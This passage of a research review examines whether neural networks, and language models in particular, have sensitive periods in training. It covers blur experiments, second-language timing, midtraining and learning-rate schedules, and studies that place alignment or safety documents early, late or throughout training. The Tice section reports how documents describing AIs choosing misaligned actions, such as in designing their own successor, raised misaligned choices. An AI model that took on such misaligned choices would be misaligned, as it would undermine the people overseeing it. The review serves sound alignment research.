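The best evidence that early training can have lasting effects comes from image recognition. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a cataract in an artificial neural network learning to recognize objects in small pictures. They blurred each picture by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. After a set number of epochs (passes through the training pictures), they switched to clear pictures and trained for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered. At worst, it made three times as many errors as a network trained on clear pictures from the start.

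The researchers then trained networks on blurred images for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. This is a proper test of timing because the amount of blur stayed the same. The blur did the most harm when it began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it came late. Kittens with one eye covered for 10 to 12 days show a similar pattern.

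Networks that began with upside-down pictures or scrambled category labels soon caught up. Even pure noise did less damage than blur. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred pictures wrongly learns that pictures have no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about pictures.

To explain the window, the researchers measured Fisher information, which indicates how much a network's predictions depend on its weights. For a small change δw in the weights, the predictions shift roughly in proportion to δw·Fδw, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Total Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, and the harm done by blur followed much the same curve. Networks that had seen blur for too long relied mainly on their top layer, even after seeing clear pictures. The window also appeared when the learning rate, which sets the size of each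 adjustment to the weights, stayed constant.

*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) extends the result to networks with two equally informative inputs. When one input was blurred early in training, the network never learned to combine the two properly, however many clear pairs it was trained on afterwards.

These experiments show that a sensitive period can arise without biological growth. They are weaker evidence that a model's values have one. Scrambled category labels did no lasting harm, and values are arguably more like those labels than like fine detail, because they concern what to do with information rather than how to perceive it.

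### Language models that start a second language late

People usually find a new language harder to learn after childhood, but adults who move abroad rarely forget their first one. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether experience alone could produce this pattern. They trained some models on two languages mixed from the start and others on one language after the other, for example six passes through German text and then six through English. Both groups received the same amount of each language.

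Unlike people, models that started the second language late learned it as well as the others or better, and they forgot the first. A human-like critical period appeared only when the researchers added a penalty halfway through training for changing the weights. With the penalty, models had more trouble learning the second language and kept more of the first.

This result is compatible with the blur experiments. German teaches a model much that is useful for English, whereas blurred pictures lack something the network needs. The puppies raised in fields without people were more like the networks trained on blurred pictures. But the language result does rule out the general claim that any successful learner becomes resistant to later learning.

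### The same documents early, late or throughout

Tice and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the timing of alignment documents. They used 4,174 multiple-choice questions that put an AI in a high-stakes situation, such as designing its own successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. For each of 2,671 of these questions, they generated thousands of documents about AIs that faced similar situations and chose well. The documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. A parallel set described AIs that chose badly.

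The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions. On these, adding the good documents throughout training reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

Ordinary training consisted of 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. Some models read the extra documents throughout both stages, about 5.5 billion tokens in all. Others read about 0.5 billion tokens of them, either during midtraining or in a short stage at the very end, where they made up half of the text. (The paper calls this stage the final 1% of training, but 1 billion tokens out of 551 billion is closer to 0.2%.)

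The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions. In the last column, the model was also told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Extra documents | When added | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| AIs behaving well | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| AIs behaving well | Midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
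| AIs behaving well | Very end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| AIs behaving badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| AIs behaving badly | Midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| AIs behaving badly | Very end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Before post-training, the documents had the largest effect in both directions when they came late in training, although the models trained on them late received only about an eleventh as many. This is good evidence that more recent training data has a larger effect.

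After post-training, models trained on the good documents throughout did about as well as those trained on them only at the end, even though the first group had eleven times as many of these documents. The gap between 13.2% and 15.2% is small compared with the variation between question wordings, and it almost disappears with the instruction.

Of the three placements of the good documents, midtraining worked least well, which counts against the idea that the middle of training is special. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the documents made up only about 1% of the midtraining text. They may have worked better at the end because they were more concentrated there.

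Bad documents led to better behaviour after post-training only when they were added throughout. Documents added late still made models worse. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference, and they trained only one model for each condition.

All this is strong evidence against the idea that a model must learn good values early or not at all. Another set of models makes the point more clearly. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from the ordinary text, then added the good documents only at the very end. Like the puppies in the fields, these models had met almost none of what they were supposed to learn about until late. Yet after post-training they chose the misaligned action only 11.9% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the models without the instruction. (With the instruction the rate was 12.4%, compared with 7.3% for models that read the documents throughout.)

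The study can't rule out a weaker kind of sensitive period, in which early documents have a more lasting effect than late ones, because no model read the documents only at the beginning. Post-training raised the misalignment rate by only 4 points in the model that read good documents throughout, compared with 14 to 18 points in the other two. This may be because early learning is harder to undo, but reading more documents could have had the same effect.

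### Midtraining as a bridge

Liu and colleagues argue that midtraining helps because it acts as a bridge between general text and the specialized data used in post-training. This explanation doesn't depend on a model's age. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens and tried five kinds of midtraining data. They then fine-tuned the models and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

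The benefits were narrow. In the largest model, midtraining on code reduced the loss on Python code from 2.174 to 1.888, while the other four kinds of data changed it by 0.001 at most. Mathematical data helped most with maths problems. Data formatted as instructions helped little with any task, though it made up only 5% of its mixture.

To measure how well a dataset bridges the gap, the researchers compared how often each token appears in different bodies of text. Their "proximity advantage" is

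(similarity of midtraining mix to target) − (similarity of general web text to target).

The larger this advantage, the more midtraining helped. The correlation was 0.87 in the smallest models and weaker in larger ones.

The same account could explain why midtrained models forget less of their general knowledge. If fine-tuning takes small enough steps, Liu and colleagues show that

forgetting ≤ −η Σ⟨∇J_P, ∇J_T⟩ + L_P η (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*).

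J_P and J_T are the losses on general text and on the target task, η is the learning rate, and L_P limits how sharply the general loss can curve. The first term is large when improving at the task makes the model worse at general text. The second depends on the gap between the task loss at the weights θ₀, where fine-tuning begins, and the best possible task loss, J_T*. Midtraining can reduce the second term by lowering the task loss before fine-tuning begins. But the formula gives only an upper limit on forgetting, so a smaller second term does not guarantee less forgetting.

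A gradual change also seemed to work better than an abrupt one. A model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.134 on Python after training on a mix of 20% code and 80% web text, compared with 2.219 after a switch to pure code. The mix also preserved more general knowledge and used about 23 billion tokens of code instead of 45 billion. But it began much earlier, after 12.6 billion tokens of training instead of 83 billion, so either the mixing or the early start could have made the difference.

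Bridging explains the results for code and maths well, but not all the effects of alignment midtraining. In the cheese experiment, documents about affordability and documents about America were presumably similar to the later chats to roughly the same degree, yet they led to different values.

### A window that the developer closes

Liu and colleagues also varied the start of midtraining and the proportion of code, using their two smallest models. A mix with 80% code gave the best results when it began early, but did much worse than a mix with 10% when it began at 105 billion tokens. Increasing the proportion of code did not make up for a late start. The three schedules below are listed from best to worst.

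| Start of midtraining | Share of code | Total code | Code weighted by learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | 10% | 8.6 billion tokens | 3.0 billion |
| 63 billion tokens | 20% | 13.0 billion tokens | 2.9 billion |
| 84 billion tokens | 30% | 13.2 billion tokens | 1.5 billion |

The later schedules contained more code and still did worse, so the amount of code cannot explain the result. Liu and colleagues suggest a "plasticity window", after which a model adapts less easily to new kinds of data. This window is the closest thing to a sensitive period in midtraining research.

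But the learning rate fell throughout training, and by 105 billion tokens it was about a tenth of its peak. The last column of the table therefore weights each token by the learning rate when the model was trained on it. By that rough measure, the latest schedule provided half as much effective training on code as the earliest. The first two schedules were almost equal, so the falling learning rate may not explain everything. It also doesn't obviously explain why 80% code should be worse than 10% late in training. The mathematical argument doesn't settle this, because it is based on the assumption that later updates have less influence.

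*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the learning rate. The study took models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters through pretraining, midtraining and fine-tuning. Models whose learning rate stayed constant until fine-tuning did worse on some measures before fine-tuning but better afterwards. Their final scores averaged about 5 points higher than those of models trained on a common schedule that reduced the rate during both pretraining and midtraining, but only about 1 point higher than those from the best alternative schedule.

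Yano and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss around the final weights. When the learning rate stays high, the model ends up in a flatter region, where small changes to the weights do less damage. According to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a short midtraining phase with an optimizer designed to find such regions reduced forgetting by 31% after later training on maths.

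A language model's window therefore seems to close at least partly because developers lower the learning rate, and they could keep it open longer. A guide dog school can't control a puppy's growth in this way. Lowering the learning rate may not explain every window, though, because the one in the blur experiments appeared even when the rate was constant.

### Mixing data in early

Choosing the order of training data is an older idea than midtraining. Liu and colleagues trace curriculum learning to work from 1993 and 2009 that began with easy or uniform examples and gradually moved to harder or more varied ones. Most recent work on language models instead changes the mix of sources over time.

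Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, applied the idea to safety. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and examples of refusals. The models read only safe text until this material was introduced.

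The best time to start safety training depended on how the researchers used the model. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were those whose safety training started 20% or 60% of the way through. After further training on harmless maths problems, starting at about 20% worked best. But when the researchers steered the model away from text it would label as harmful, including the labels from the beginning worked best.

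Models that started on safety material earlier also received more of it, because it continued until the end of training. Sam and colleagues argue that timing matters separately from amount, since the models with the most material were not always the safest. That is reasonable, but the same result could occur if less than the maximum amount worked best. As in the study by Tice and colleagues, no model received the material only early in training.

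Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, controlled for the amount of data by giving small models a fixed quantity of text about music, divided between pretraining and a later stage devoted to music. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry and measured how much the models had forgotten about music.

Models that got all their music data in the later stage were best at music immediately afterwards. But the more of that data the researchers had moved into pretraining, the more music knowledge the models retained after being trained on chemistry. The researchers conclude that it is best to split the data between the two stages, because early exposure makes the knowledge last and later training makes it specialized.

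In another experiment, every model trained on music until it stopped improving. They all ended up about equally good at it, but the models whose pretraining had included music forgot less of it during later training on chemistry. A developer who tested the models before the chemistry stage would have missed this benefit. A guide dog school faces a similar problem if it evaluates a puppy's rearing before harness training begins.

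Other work supports early mixing. *Mix Early, Forget Less* reports that models forgot less when relevant data made up a few per cent of pretraining. Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, repeated a specialized dataset 10 to 50 times during pretraining and advises developers to add such data as early as possible. Models can also avoid forgetting without early mixing. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) cites studies in which models that continued to predict text kept their earlier knowledge better than models trained on labelled examples.

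Feng and colleagues' experiment with a fixed amount of music is the best evidence that timing can matter for a language model. What the model learns from the same data can last longer if some of that data comes earlier. But the earlier data was spread through pretraining among other text, so the benefit may come from mixing and not from the model's age. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that mixing helps late in training too, as models learned more from the same amount of specialized data when fine-tuning also included general text.

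A developer could distinguish between the two explanations by putting the same music in only the first tenth of pretraining, in only the last tenth, or evenly throughout, with a constant learning rate. If models have a sensitive period, the music should survive the chemistry stage best when it comes in the first tenth. If mixing protects the music, it should survive best when spread evenly.
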